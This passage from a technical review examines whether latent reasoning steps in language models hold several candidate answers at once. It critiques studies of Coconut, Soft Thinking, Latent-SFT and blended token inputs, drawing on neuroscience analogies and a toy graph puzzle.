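The simulations matter most here because they show that the method would have detected two plans of the expected kind. The early plan also predicted which target the monkey chose on trials without a cue, so the method was measuring something relevant to behaviour. Dekleva and colleagues caution that their task was easy and allowed plenty of time, which may have encouraged the monkeys to plan one reach at a time.

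A version of this test for the Rex puzzle would need two kinds of single-branch puzzle, one in which dax links only to wug and one in which it links only to zug. The researcher should attach the missing link to another node instead of deleting it, so that both names appear equally often in every puzzle. Hidden states from these puzzles serve as examples of "only wug" and "only zug", and averaging one of each gives a simulated mixture. The researcher can then check whether states from real forks fall near one group, near the other, or among the simulated mixtures. Fork states that resemble none of the three groups could still hold both candidates, because a real mixture may not look like an average.

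If a network always starts with the branch named first, shuffling the sentences will make the branches look equally likely when results are averaged across puzzles. The researcher should record the sentence order in each puzzle and check whether it predicts the preferred branch.

### Switching between candidates

If a neuron responds to two stimuli with a rate halfway between its responses to each alone, it could be representing a mixture of the two or switching between them. Caruso, Mohl and colleagues (2018), in *Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns*, studied this in the inferior colliculus, an early stage of the hearing system. They trained monkeys to look towards each sound when one or two were played. The monkeys succeeded on roughly three quarters of the trials with two sounds, so their brains must have kept information about both. Yet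 in 81% of cases, a neuron's response to the pair was closer to the average of its two single-sound responses than to their sum.

Caruso and colleagues then looked at the spike counts on individual trials. The counts could match sound A on some trials and sound B on others, lie consistently in between, always match the same sound, or fall outside the range of the two. They compared these four explanations for 363 combinations of a neuron and a pair of sounds. In 72 combinations, one of the four had a probability above 95%. That explanation was switching between trials in 50 combinations, intermediate counts in 18, and counts outside the range in 4.

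The intermediate counts were still ambiguous, since a neuron that switches several times within a trial also ends up with a count in the middle. For this reason, Caruso and colleagues modelled the firing rate for the pair as a mixture that can change over time:

$$\lambda_{AB}(t) = \alpha(t)\,\lambda_A(t) + (1-\alpha(t))\,\lambda_B(t)$$

Here $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the rates for each sound alone. If the weight $\alpha$ stays near 0.5 throughout a trial, the neuron is averaging, and if it swings between high and low values, the neuron is switching. The intermediate cases included both kinds. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* reports switching in a visual area too, and *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway* adds that different neurons may represent different objects at the same moment,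 so a population could represent both objects even though each neuron responds to only one at a time. A probe of a language model should therefore read the whole hidden state, since individual units could each respond to only one candidate.

The comparison between mixtures and intermediate values also works for probe scores. The researcher subtracts zug's score from wug's on each puzzle and plots the differences. Two peaks, one on each side of zero, suggest that the network holds one name at a time. A single peak at zero is consistent with the network holding both names or neither, and the researcher can tell which from the size of the separate scores. Switching within a trial can affect a spike count, which covers 600 milliseconds or more, but a hidden state is a single vector, so alternation can mislead only if the researcher pools several vectors.

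In rats, neural activity can alternate very regularly between representations of two possible futures. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, recorded from rats running towards a fork in a maze. Hippocampal neurons that fire in particular places represented the left arm in one cycle of a brain rhythm, lasting about 125 milliseconds, and the right arm in the next. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, review evidence that the prefrontal cortex separates future paths in the same way.

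Random fluctuations also produce some alternation, so Kay and colleagues compared the data with shuffled versions. They found 141 periods in which the decoded arm changed on at least four successive cycles. Shuffling the order of the cycles across the whole dataset rarely produced as much alternation as in the real data ($P$ = 0.0034). They also tested each period against shuffles of its own recording session, and 93 of the 141 were significant. The decoded arm did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn, so the activity probably wasn't just an early sign of the choice.

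The same shuffle works on latent steps if the researcher counts wug and blicket as one branch and zug and plim as the other, because a search moves outwards through the graph. If a model takes six latent steps and favours each branch on three of them, 2 of the 20 possible orders alternate perfectly. One perfect alternation is weak evidence because it has a 10% probability by chance. Over 200 such puzzles, about 20 perfect alternations would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a count of 60 would be very hard to explain without real alternation.

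### Sampling many continuations from one state

Another way to avoid averaging over problems is to stop a model at a single latent step and have it finish the same problem many times. If the state is fixed, differences between the continuations come from random sampling of the words. Cui and colleagues did this with GPT-2 on GSM8k. They used their own version of Coconut, which continues to be trained with fewer latent steps, because ordinary Coconut tended to give the answer immediately when stopped early.

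After one to five latent steps, they sampled 100 continuations in words. For comparison, they had a model write the same number of steps, always choosing the most probable token, and then sampled 100 continuations. Each cell gives the latent result first and the written result second. Pass@100 is the share of problems with at least one right answer among the 100, and the majority vote uses the most common answer.

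| Steps before sampling | Distinct next steps | Distinct final answers | Pass@100 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 / 3.68 | 28.35 / 9.32 | 82.3% / 62.2% | 44.2% / 44.1% |
| 2 | 20.38 / 3.31 | 25.50 / 6.59 | 78.6% / 55.3% | 41.7% / 44.1% |
| 3 | 20.00 / 2.73 | 21.82 / 4.17 | 75.7% / 48.3% | 40.0% / 42.7% |
| 4 | 17.22 / 2.01 | 17.74 / 2.42 | 70.4% / 45.9% | 39.7% / 43.5% |
| 5 | 15.84 / 1.27 | 15.84 / 1.37 | 69.1% / 44.1% | 39.4% / 43.6% |

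Cui and colleagues conclude that a latent step can encode more possibilities than written text. They also argue that a true breadth-first search would keep accumulating possibilities, so they take the falling counts as evidence that the model prunes some early. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a problem has fewer open options as it nears its end. After five latent steps, the next step is the final answer, so the two latent counts in the last row are the same.

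The number of distinct continuations is also a poor measure of how many candidates a state holds, because occasional mistakes inflate it. If a state has settled on one answer with a probability of 85% but gives fifteen mistaken answers 1% each, 100 samples will contain about 10.5 different answers on average. A state evenly divided between two candidates will produce only 2.

The written baseline also exaggerates the contrast. The model writes the early steps by always choosing the most probable token, which commits it to one route before sampling begins. A fairer comparison would sample those steps too, separately for each of the 100 continuations, to show how much the continuations vary when the model isn't forced onto one route.

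High variety could come from a state that holds several candidates or from one that contains little information about the problem. On the version of the Rex puzzle with lorps and feps, suppose 100 continuations from the second latent step begin with wug 52 times and zug 48 times. We would expect this split if the state held both candidates. If the continuations instead begin with wug, zug, fep and lorp about 25 times each, the variety is higher, but half of them start from nodes that Rex can't reach, which suggests that the state contains little information about the problem.

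On arithmetic problems, researchers would need a list of valid next steps to make this distinction. They should then report how much of the total goes to valid steps and how evenly it is spread among them. To show where the variety comes from, they could use two baselines, one that samples from the question alone, with no latent steps, and one that replaces the latent steps with their averages over many problems. If the valid alternatives are as common in these baselines as with the original latent steps, they come from the question, and the latent step needn't contain them. A network trained to hold only one candidate would provide a third baseline.

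The Pass@100 results also don't settle whether a representation holds several hypotheses at once. A higher score is encouraging because it means the right answer has some probability, but a model that spreads its guesses over 28 answers has more chances to hit the right one than a model that spreads them over 9.

Cui and colleagues interpret the weak majority-vote results as a sign that latent models fail to concentrate on the right candidate. In their second experiment, the models completed all their reasoning in latent steps and sampled only the final answer. If an answer is a single token, a majority vote over many samples will nearly always pick the most probable token, which the model would have chosen without sampling. A vote therefore can't improve much on the model's normal accuracy, whatever else the state contains. With CODI, for example, majority voting scored 42.2%, compared with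 the model's normal accuracy of 43.6%, while Pass@100 was 70.4%.

The second experiment also gives mixed support for the claim that stricter training leaves fewer possibilities. With GPT-2, the average number of distinct answers was 15.84 for the modified Coconut, 12.96 for CODI, 13.57 for SIM-CoT and only 3.21 for CoLaR, one of the two methods that train the latent steps more directly. Llama-3.2-1B showed no such gap. Its averages were 10.0, 6.39, 7.46 and 7.63 in the same order, so CoLaR had slightly more distinct answers than CODI.

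Sampling can also provide labels for a probe. Zur and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's hidden states can predict the distribution of answers it will later give. A probe could do this even if the state didn't hold several candidates, because harder problems have more varied answers and the probe may only be detecting difficulty. A stricter test would compare problems with equally varied answers and check whether the probe can predict which alternatives appear. This test also needs the baseline from the question's last token, because the likely mistakes may be predictable from the question alone.

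### A measure of parallel reasoning chains

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, propose a direct measure of how many chains of reasoning a model follows at once. They apply it to models trained with their own method, Latent-SFT, in which each latent step is a weighted average of token embeddings that compresses a fixed number of written tokens, usually two or four. These models appear to reason well. With two tokens per step, Llama-3.2-1B scored 52.4% on GSM8k in 12.8 latent steps, compared with 49.4% and about 70 tokens for written reasoning.

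To get a set of possible chains, Deng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write alternative solutions to the GSM8k test problems and removed those that were wrong or too similar. For a problem about ducks that lay 16 eggs, of which 3 go to breakfast and 4 to muffins, the reference solution computes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and then 9 × 2 = 18. An alternative computes 3 + 4 = 7 and then (16 − 7) × 2 = 18. Of the 1,319 problems, 1,310 had more than one chain.

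The measure matches each latent step with the tokens at the corresponding place in each chain. Let $m_{c,t}$ be the probability that latent step $t$ gives to the matching tokens of chain $c$, counting only its 100 most probable tokens. The score of a chain is the average of the logarithms over all $T$ steps, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log(m_{c,t} + \varepsilon), \qquad P_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H(P)}$$

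The small constant $\varepsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and $H$ uses natural logarithms. The result, called effective global parallelism, is 1 if one chain has all the weight and 4 if four chains share it equally. Deng and colleagues treat any value above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning. Most problems exceeded this threshold, and the average was between 3 and 4.

They describe 1.7 as roughly a 70/30 split between two chains, but a 70/30 split gives 1.84. A value of 1.7 corresponds to about 78/22, so the threshold is more lenient than they intended. A bigger problem is that quite different models produce the same value. With two possible chains, the formula gives:

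| What the latent steps contain | $N_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|
| Both chains equally at every step | 2 |
| One chain at 90% on odd steps, the other at 90% on even steps | 2 |
| Only tokens that the two chains share | 2 |
| Neither chain at any step | 2 |
| One chain at 75% and the other at 25% at every step | 1.75 |

Alternation scores as high as a true mixture because the measure averages over steps before it compares the chains. In the second row, each chain's score is the average of $\log 0.9$ and $\log 0.1$, so the two chains tie. The fourth row shows a more basic flaw. If the latent steps contain neither chain, both chains get the same very low score, softmax divides the weight equally between them, and the measure reaches its maximum. An average of 3 to 4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many chains each problem had.

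Overlap between chains probably matters in practice. The two solutions to the duck problem share most of their numbers and symbols. Latent-SFT also puts several tokens from one chain into each latent step by design, which gives each step more chances to match another chain. Deng and colleagues found that the measure rises when each latent step compresses more tokens. They interpret this as greater parallelism, but more overlap would also raise the measure.

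Averaging the logarithms also affects the last row of the table. At a typical step, a 75/25 split leaves some weight on the weaker chain. But over six steps, a chain that is three times as probable at each step becomes 729 times as probable overall, and the effective number of complete chains is 1.01. The value of 1.75 describes a typical step, so it can't show that the model follows two complete solutions.

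Deng and colleagues also present one problem in which the measure stays above 1.7 at every step. This would rule out simple alternation for that problem, but that problem has the highest overall value of the measure, and the other difficulties still apply. Even a perfect version of the measure would not show hypothesis superposition, because every alternative chain is a correct solution with the same answer.

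A better version would include chains that lead to wrong answers, such as those from common mistakes, and would ignore tokens that the chains share. It would calculate the effective number separately at each latent step and report how much probability falls outside all the chains. Chains from other problems would give a baseline for accidental matches, and a model trained on written reasoning would show what value the measure takes when the model commits to one token at a time.

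## Feeding in a known mixture and measuring what survives

Nobody knows in advance what a trained latent step contains, so researchers can't check a readout of it against the right answer. They can if they make the vector themselves. The simplest way is to blend the embeddings of two words in chosen proportions:

$$e(w) = w\,e_{\text{wug}} + (1-w)\,e_{\text{zug}}$$

The researcher puts this vector into a slot where the model would normally receive one word. If $w$ is 0.7, the right reading is 70% wug and 30% zug. The researcher also runs the model with only "wug" in the slot, and again with only "zug", to get the hidden states for each word alone. The researcher can then check at each layer whether the blend's state stays between the other two. If the model's output forms its next input, the researcher can also follow the blend over several steps.

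### Soft Thinking mostly follows its top word

Soft Thinking feeds a blend back into the model at every reasoning step. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran it on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The last two columns show versions with added randomness.

| Model | Always the top word | Sampled words | Soft Thinking | With Dirichlet noise | With Gumbel noise |
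|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.1 | 83.4 |

Plain Soft Thinking did worse than sampling ordinary words in all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's reasoning on competition mathematics. They compared the model's next-word predictions when it was given the blend, the blend's top word alone and its second word alone. They measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. The blend's prediction was nearly always close to the top word's, and its divergence from the second word's was often close to the maximum.

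How much this proves depends on how even the blends were. Suppose the two words lead to completely different predictions, and a network preserves the blend perfectly by averaging those predictions in the right proportions. For a 60/40 blend, the divergence would be 0.24 bits from the top word's prediction and 0.40 bits from the second word's. Complete collapse would give 0 and 1, so the test would easily distinguish preservation from collapse. For a 95/5 blend, however, perfect preservation would give 0.03 and 0.85, which looks much like collapse.

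A second experiment avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues picked steps where the top two words led to clearly different predictions and set the weights to 60/40 by hand. At each layer, they applied the logit lens and counted how many of the top five tokens for each word alone were also in the blend's top ten, which has room for both lists. Over the first two or three layers, the overlap with both words rose. In later layers, the overlap with the first word became complete while the overlap with the second declined, though not to zero, because the two words' lists shared some tokens.

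This is better evidence of collapse, but the word with 60% of the mixture was also the one to which the model had given the higher probability at that point. The surrounding text, rather than the mixture weights, could therefore have determined the outcome. Repeating the test with 60% on the other word would distinguish between the two explanations.

If Soft Thinking collapses to a single word at each step, it should resemble greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its top word. Wu and colleagues joined the top words from every soft step and compared the result with the model's greedy text. The joined text was much more similar to the greedy text than an ordinary sampled text was, although the similarity declined as the reasoning went on.

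Adding randomness brought the scores back up. The better of the two methods adds a random number $g_k$, drawn from a skewed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of each word before computing the blend's weights:

$$p'_k = \frac{e^{(\log p_k + g_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\log p_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread. With Gumbel noise, the top word is a random draw with exactly the original probabilities, so a model that responds only to the top word will behave just as it does with ordinary sampling. The recovery from 72.1 to about 78.5 in the first model is therefore what collapse predicts. Only the remaining advantage over sampling, between 0.4 and 1.1 points, could come from the other words in the blend. Some of that may be due to tuning, since Wu and colleagues tried seven temperatures before choosing 0.5.

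### Blends that were hardly blends

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B and found that logit lens entropy had nearly the same profile across the layers in Soft Thinking as in ordinary written reasoning. But the two runs had produced different texts, so they next changed one input at a time. At every fiftieth step of a Soft Thinking run, they replaced the blend with its top word and left all earlier blends in place.

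In QwQ-32B, the hidden states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For the smaller Qwen2-1.5B it was 0.998. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the model treats a blend as a single word, because QwQ-32B's blends were mostly one word to begin with. The entropy of their weights averaged only 0.18 nats, about what a 96/4 split between two words gives. If the two embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, such a blend has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its top word before it enters the network. A network that preserved every blend perfectly could therefore have scored as high as QwQ-32B did. An even blend would be a better test because its similarity would start at 0.71.

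The standard deviation of the entropy was 0.34, almost twice the mean, so a minority of steps must have had much more even blends. Reporting the similarity for only those steps would have been more informative.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues address this problem in an appendix by giving the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal weight. In both models, the logit lens predictions in the middle layers were again close to those for the top word alone. The input no longer favours any word, so if the state really does resemble the one for the top word, the preceding text must have favoured that word. Alternatively, the lens may be unable to distinguish between the words in those layers. A good baseline would be the divergence between the predictions for the top word alone and those for each of the other words alone. The paper instead uses a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, which is so different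 from most predictions that almost any two inputs would look similar by comparison.

The collapse seems to have been incomplete, judging by the accuracy figures. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, QwQ-32B scored 94.0% with equal blends of three words and used 5,388 tokens on average. With ordinary Soft Thinking weights and the same stopping rule, it scored 96.8% and used about 4,000. If the model had reduced every blend to its top word, changing the weights should have made no difference.

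### Equal blends during pretraining

To see where collapse comes from, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal blends of randomly chosen words to Pythia-1B, a model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. In the finished model, the entropy of the logit lens distribution dropped sharply in the last layers, however many words were in the blend, while in a copy with random weights it stayed near the maximum. Entropy at the last layer began near the maximum and fell gradually over training. They conclude that pretraining teaches models to commit to a single token.

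The experiment shows that training makes the output more concentrated, but not that this happens because words drop out of the blend. The last layer predicts the next word, and a state that holds both "grass" and "sky" might give a high probability to "is". The random network is a poor comparison because its prediction is nearly uniform for any input, including a single word. Single, unblended words would be a better baseline. If they produce the same entropy as the blends in the trained model, low entropy is no evidence of what happened to the blend.

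### Recovering the weight

Backour avoids this difficulty by comparing the blend's state with the states for its ingredients. One demonstration blends words for things with obvious colours, such as 50% blood, 25% grass and 25% sky, and inserts the resulting vector into the question "What color is [slot]?" A model that kept the proportions would answer red half the time. Averaged over six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the model gave the colour of the 50% word a probability of 99.5%. In a map of 325 three-way blends, nearly all produced one almost pure colour, with narrow borders between the colour regions.

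For a closer look, Backour built 1,000 questions with two possible answers, such as whether lead or a feather is heavy or light. A question qualified only if the trained models gave each plain word's correct answer a probability of at least 50%. If $h(w)$ is the hidden state for a blend with weight $w$ on the first word, the recovered weight is

$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\big(h(w)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}.$$

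The recovered weight measures how far along the line from $h(0)$ to $h(1)$ the blend's state lies. Suppose the state is (0, 0) for the second word, (2, 0) for the first and (1.8, 0.5) for a blend of 70% first word and 30% second. The recovered weight is 1.8 × 2 / 4 = 0.9, so the network has increased the first word's weight from 0.7 to 0.9. The 0.5 doesn't affect the result because that part of the state is perpendicular to the line.

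The calibration score summarises the error over all weights:

$$\text{CALIB} = 1 - \frac{1}{Z}\,\underset{w}{\mathrm{average}}\,\lvert \alpha(w) - w\rvert$$

A score of 1 means that every weight survives exactly. The constant $Z$ makes the score 0 for a network that turns every blend into whichever word has more than half the weight. If the tested weights are evenly spread from 0 to 1, such a network has an average error of 0.25, so $Z$ is 0.25. The table shows last-layer scores for trained models and for networks of the same architecture with random parameters, averaged over five random draws.

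| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

Trained models preserve the mixture weights less well than untrained ones at every size, and the gap generally widens as models grow. The architecture alone also causes some distortion. In Qwen3.5-4B, the trained network's score falls steadily from 0.820 after the first layer to 0.332 after the last. In Gemma-4-E4B, it drops to 0.385 a quarter of the way through the layers, recovers to 0.539 halfway and ends at 0.475. A low score at one layer therefore doesn't mean the mixture is permanently lost.

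*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern with a different method. When researchers moved gradually from one prompt's hidden state to another's, the output barely changed for a while and then switched abruptly. Networks with random weights had no such stable regions, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. This suggests that collapse is part of how trained networks sort inputs into distinct meanings, and isn't specific to reasoning.

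The calibration score measures whether the weights survive, which is a stricter requirement than whether both candidates do. The hand-built network of Zhu and colleagues holds both candidates and follows both branches, but it evens out the weights at every step, so nearly any blend of wug and zug comes out as an even mixture. The recovered weight is then 0.5 whatever the researcher put in, the average error is 0.25, and the score is 0. A low score is therefore a reason to check the curve of $\alpha(w)$, where a jump from 0 to 1 indicates collapse and a flat stretch at 0.5 indicates that both words survive without their weights.

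Averaging over questions can produce a smooth curve even when the individual questions switch abruptly at different weights, so the researcher should calculate the error for each question before averaging.

### What happens when the output becomes the next input

Soft Thinking turns the model's output into its next input, and Backour shows that this loop can destroy a mixture even if the layers carry it perfectly. In the Rex puzzle with "every zug is a plim", let $w$ be the weight on the wug branch. The model runs once with only wug in the slot and once with only zug. In each run, the researcher records the log-odds of blicket over plim:

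$$\Delta_A = \log\frac{q_{\text{wug}}(\text{blicket})}{q_{\text{wug}}(\text{plim})}, \qquad \Delta_B = \log\frac{q_{\text{zug}}(\text{blicket})}{q_{\text{zug}}(\text{plim})}$$

Here $q$ is the model's predicted probability. Usually $\Delta_A$ is positive, because blicket follows wug, and $\Delta_B$ is negative. If the layers preserve the blend exactly, the output scores for the blend are a weighted average of the scores in the two runs, and so are the log-odds:

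$$\ell = w\Delta_A + (1-w)\Delta_B$$

It is convenient to replace $w$ with the lead $u = 2w - 1$, which is 1 for pure wug, 0 for an even split and −1 for pure zug. Substituting $w = (1+u)/2$ gives

$$\ell = b + Lu, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta_A+\Delta_B}{2}, \qquad L = \frac{\Delta_A-\Delta_B}{2}.$$

Backour calls $L$ the coupling. It is large when the two branches make very different predictions. The field, $b$, is a preference for one of the next words that both branches share. For two options, softmax turns log-odds of $\ell$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, which is the next weight $w'$. Since $2/(1+e^{-\ell}) - 1 = \tanh(\ell/2)$, the next lead is

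$$u' = \tanh\!\left(\frac{b+Lu}{2}\right).$$

With no field, an even split stays even. Near an even split, $\tanh x$ is almost equal to $x$, so each step multiplies a small lead by about $L/2$. The lead grows if $L$ is above 2 and shrinks if $L$ is below 2. At $L = 2$, each branch gives its own next word 88% of the probability shared between blicket and plim.

The table shows the percentage on the wug branch over five steps, with no field:

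| Coupling | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L=4$ | 55 | 60 | 69 | 82 | 93 | 97 |
| $L=4$ | 45 | 40 | 31 | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| $L=2$ | 70 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 67 | 66 |
| $L=1$ | 70 | 60 | 55 | 52 | 51 | 51 |
| $L=1$ | 30 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| $L=1$ | 100 | 73 | 61 | 56 | 53 | 51 |

With a coupling of 4, a 55/45 split becomes about 97/3 in five steps and then settles at 98/2. With a coupling of 1, all splits drift towards 50/50. In the last row, the first input contained only wug, yet five steps later the two branches have almost equal weight. A lasting 50/50 split in a readout therefore doesn't show that a mixture has survived.

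Even a lasting uneven split is weak evidence of preservation if there is a field. With $L = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, every starting point ends at about 72/28. The field can also reverse a majority: with $L = 4$ and $b = 0.4$, a run that starts at 45/55 reaches an even split after one step and then moves to the wug branch. To test for preservation, the researcher should start from at least two different splits and check whether they stay different.

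### Is the softmax to blame?

Averaging scores before the softmax isn't the same as averaging probabilities. A faithful mixture would take $w$ times the prediction from wug plus $1-w$ times the prediction from zug. With no field, that rule gives

$$u' = u\,\tanh(L/2).$$

For a coupling of 4, the faithful rule multiplies the lead by 0.96 at each step, so the 55/45 split is still 54/46 after five steps. The growth to 97/3 is therefore a distortion caused by the softmax loop. For a coupling of 1, the faithful rule multiplies the lead by 0.46 at each step, which is about as fast as the loop loses it. The drift to 50/50 comes from the similarity of the two branches' predictions, not from the softmax, and even an exact calculation with probabilities would soon lose the initial split.

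Backour's main empirical result is a measurement of the coupling in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, made by following the two branches separately for 50 steps on each of the 1,000 questions. The coupling mostly stayed above 2 and the field was much smaller, which puts both models in the range where a small lead grows. Backour also divided the measured couplings by a temperature. When the resulting coupling fell to about 2, runs starting from 75/25 and 25/75 stopped separating and began to merge. This is a limited test, because the runs applied the feedback equation itself to the measured couplings, so the switch had to occur near the threshold.

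Changing the temperature can't solve the problem, because no coupling preserves every split. Even at a coupling of exactly 2, a 70/30 split slowly weakens. Backour also proved that keeping the weights of $K$ words constant can require a correction with at least $K-1$ numbers that depend on the context, so one fixed adjustment won't generally work.

### Models trained on blended inputs

Pretrained models have never seen a blended word, so practice might help them handle blends better. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, to train Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The reasoning steps during training were probability-weighted blends of words with added random noise. A second version, called fuzzy, had the same noise but a temperature so low that each blend was practically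 a single word, which makes it a good control for the blending.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B after training on GSM8K. All the models wrote ordinary words when tested. Pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 attempts.

| Training | GSM8K, top word | GSM8K, Pass@32 | MATH-500, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary words | 75.9% | 94.1% | 72.4% |
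| Fuzzy (noise only) | 76.7% | 97.4% | 83.2% |
| Soft (blends and noise) | 77.2% | 97.9% | 84.8% |

Training on blends kept the answers more varied than training on words did. But the fuzzy version gave nearly all of this benefit without real blends, so most of it seems to come from the noise. Butt and colleagues also found that ordinary words generally worked best at test time, even for models trained on blends.

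Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, report larger gains from blends. At each step, their method samples several words, normally three, and combines their embeddings. Before further training, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 35.8% over six mathematics benchmarks with ordinary words and 40.5% with blends. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 37.7% and 41.6%. Weighting the words by probability instead of equally made little difference.

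These gains seem to conflict with collapse, but they may largely come from the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, since the blended runs were shorter. When the limit was 5,120 tokens, the untrained model's score with ordinary words rose to 39.6%, which closes most of the gap. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and found that blends with Gumbel noise gained about a point at most.

Collapse could also explain the shorter answers. A word with a probability of 80% makes up at least two of three samples about 90% of the time. If the model follows the majority, it will choose the most probable word more often than with ordinary sampling, as it would at a lower temperature. Ordinary sampling at several lower temperatures, with a generous token limit, would show how much of the gain remains.

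In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) trained models on written solutions, but replaced each word with a random blend of the correct word and the model's own prediction. With Gemma2-2B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.7% to 48.5%. Random noise alone raised it to at most 45.6%, so the content of the blend mattered here. But when the model trained on blends also received them at test time, its accuracy fell to 43.3%. Blends at test time lowered the ordinary model's accuracy less, from 44.7% to 41.6%.

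The training objective may explain this. The model always had to predict the next word of the correct solution, even when part of the blend came from a wrong guess. It could do this by learning to ignore the wrong word, which would encourage collapse. Fahes and colleagues also chose the proportions from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, so most of the blends were close to one of their two ingredients.

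The strongest case for trained blends is Latent-SFT, a method developed by Deng and colleagues. Its models reason in blends at test time and do slightly better than with written reasoning. When Deng and colleagues used raw hidden states instead of blends as latent steps, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 52.4% to 41.1%. Blends clearly work for this model, but these results don't establish whether it keeps rival candidates separate or has learned a compressed code for a single solution.

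None of these four papers reports feeding the trained model a chosen mixture and recovering the mixture's weights. Latent-SFT would suit this test particularly well, because a researcher could change the mixture weights in its latent steps without giving the model an unfamiliar type of input.

### From artificial blends to learned latent steps

A learned latent step may keep several hypotheses even when an artificial blend collapses, because latent training can reward a model for keeping a blend intact and pretraining never does. Backour tested only pretrained models and acknowledges that the results may not cover every form of continuous reasoning. The earlier readouts showed that small networks trained from scratch with latent steps give weight to rival nodes.

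Wu and colleagues attribute collapse to a bias in both the transformer architecture and next-word training. The architecture can't make collapse unavoidable, since the hand-built transformer follows many branches at once. Backour's results support this, because the untrained networks distort blends much less than the trained ones do.

Unlike Soft Thinking, Coconut has no softmax between latent steps, so the feedback equation and its threshold don't apply. Its latent steps are last-layer hidden states, which look very different from word embeddings. When Deng and colleagues plotted both for a Llama model, the two formed clearly separate groups. Feeding in a blend of embeddings is therefore the wrong test for Coconut, which never receives one as a latent step.

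A more suitable test would blend Coconut's own latent steps. The researcher could take the second latent step from each of the two earlier single-branch puzzles, then insert each step on its own, and blends of the two in different proportions, into the same run on the full Rex puzzle. Measuring the recovered weight at later layers and at the next latent step would show whether the proportions survive. Running the same test on two CoT2 networks, one trained to hold many candidates and one trained to hold a single candidate, would show what each outcome looks like. Survival would be more informative than collapse, because a real mixture may not look like an average of the two steps.

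## Changing one candidate and watching the others

To test whether a model uses both wug and zug, a researcher can change one name in the latent step, leave the other alone and see what happens at the next step.

The tests below use the longer version of the Rex puzzle, in which wug leads to blicket and zug leads to plim. Fep leads to gorple, the wrong option, but Rex can't reach fep. Each test intervenes on the second latent step, which should hold wug and zug, and then reads the steps that follow.

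### Three interventions at the fork

Erasure removes zug from the state. If the model develops both branches, the next step should still contain blicket but not plim. The researcher has to check the very next step, because dax can restore zug, as it does in the hand-built network of Zhu and colleagues.

Replacement removes zug and adds fep at the same strength. If the model develops both branches, gorple should appear at the next step instead of plim, and blicket should appear as usual. In the hand-built network, seven names (Rex, dax, wug, zug, fep, blicket and gorple) would each have a weight of 0.38, and plim would have none. Because blicket and gorple would have equal weight, a network that had answered blicket with certainty would no longer favor either one.

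A late-evidence test makes the leading candidate wrong after the model has started reasoning. Suppose the state favours wug, which leads to the target. The researcher lets the model take two latent steps, then moves those steps into a puzzle where wug links to plim and zug links to blicket. The model should reach blicket at the next step if it was developing both branches, but if it had dropped zug, it would first have to return to dax and find zug again.

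The table shows what four kinds of model would do, assuming that each can follow a link only once per latent step:

| How the model works | Erase zug | Replace zug with fep | Exchange the links from wug and zug |
|---|---|---|---|
| It develops both branches | Plim is missing and blicket stays | Gorple replaces plim and blicket stays | Blicket appears after one step |
| It follows wug and keeps zug in reserve | Blicket appears as before | Blicket appears, but gorple doesn't | Blicket appears after two steps, once the model turns to zug |
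| It has settled on wug, and later steps ignore zug | Blicket appears as before | Blicket appears, but gorple doesn't | Blicket appears after three steps, once the model has found zug again |
| It works out each step afresh from the question | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Blicket appears after one step, whatever the state held |

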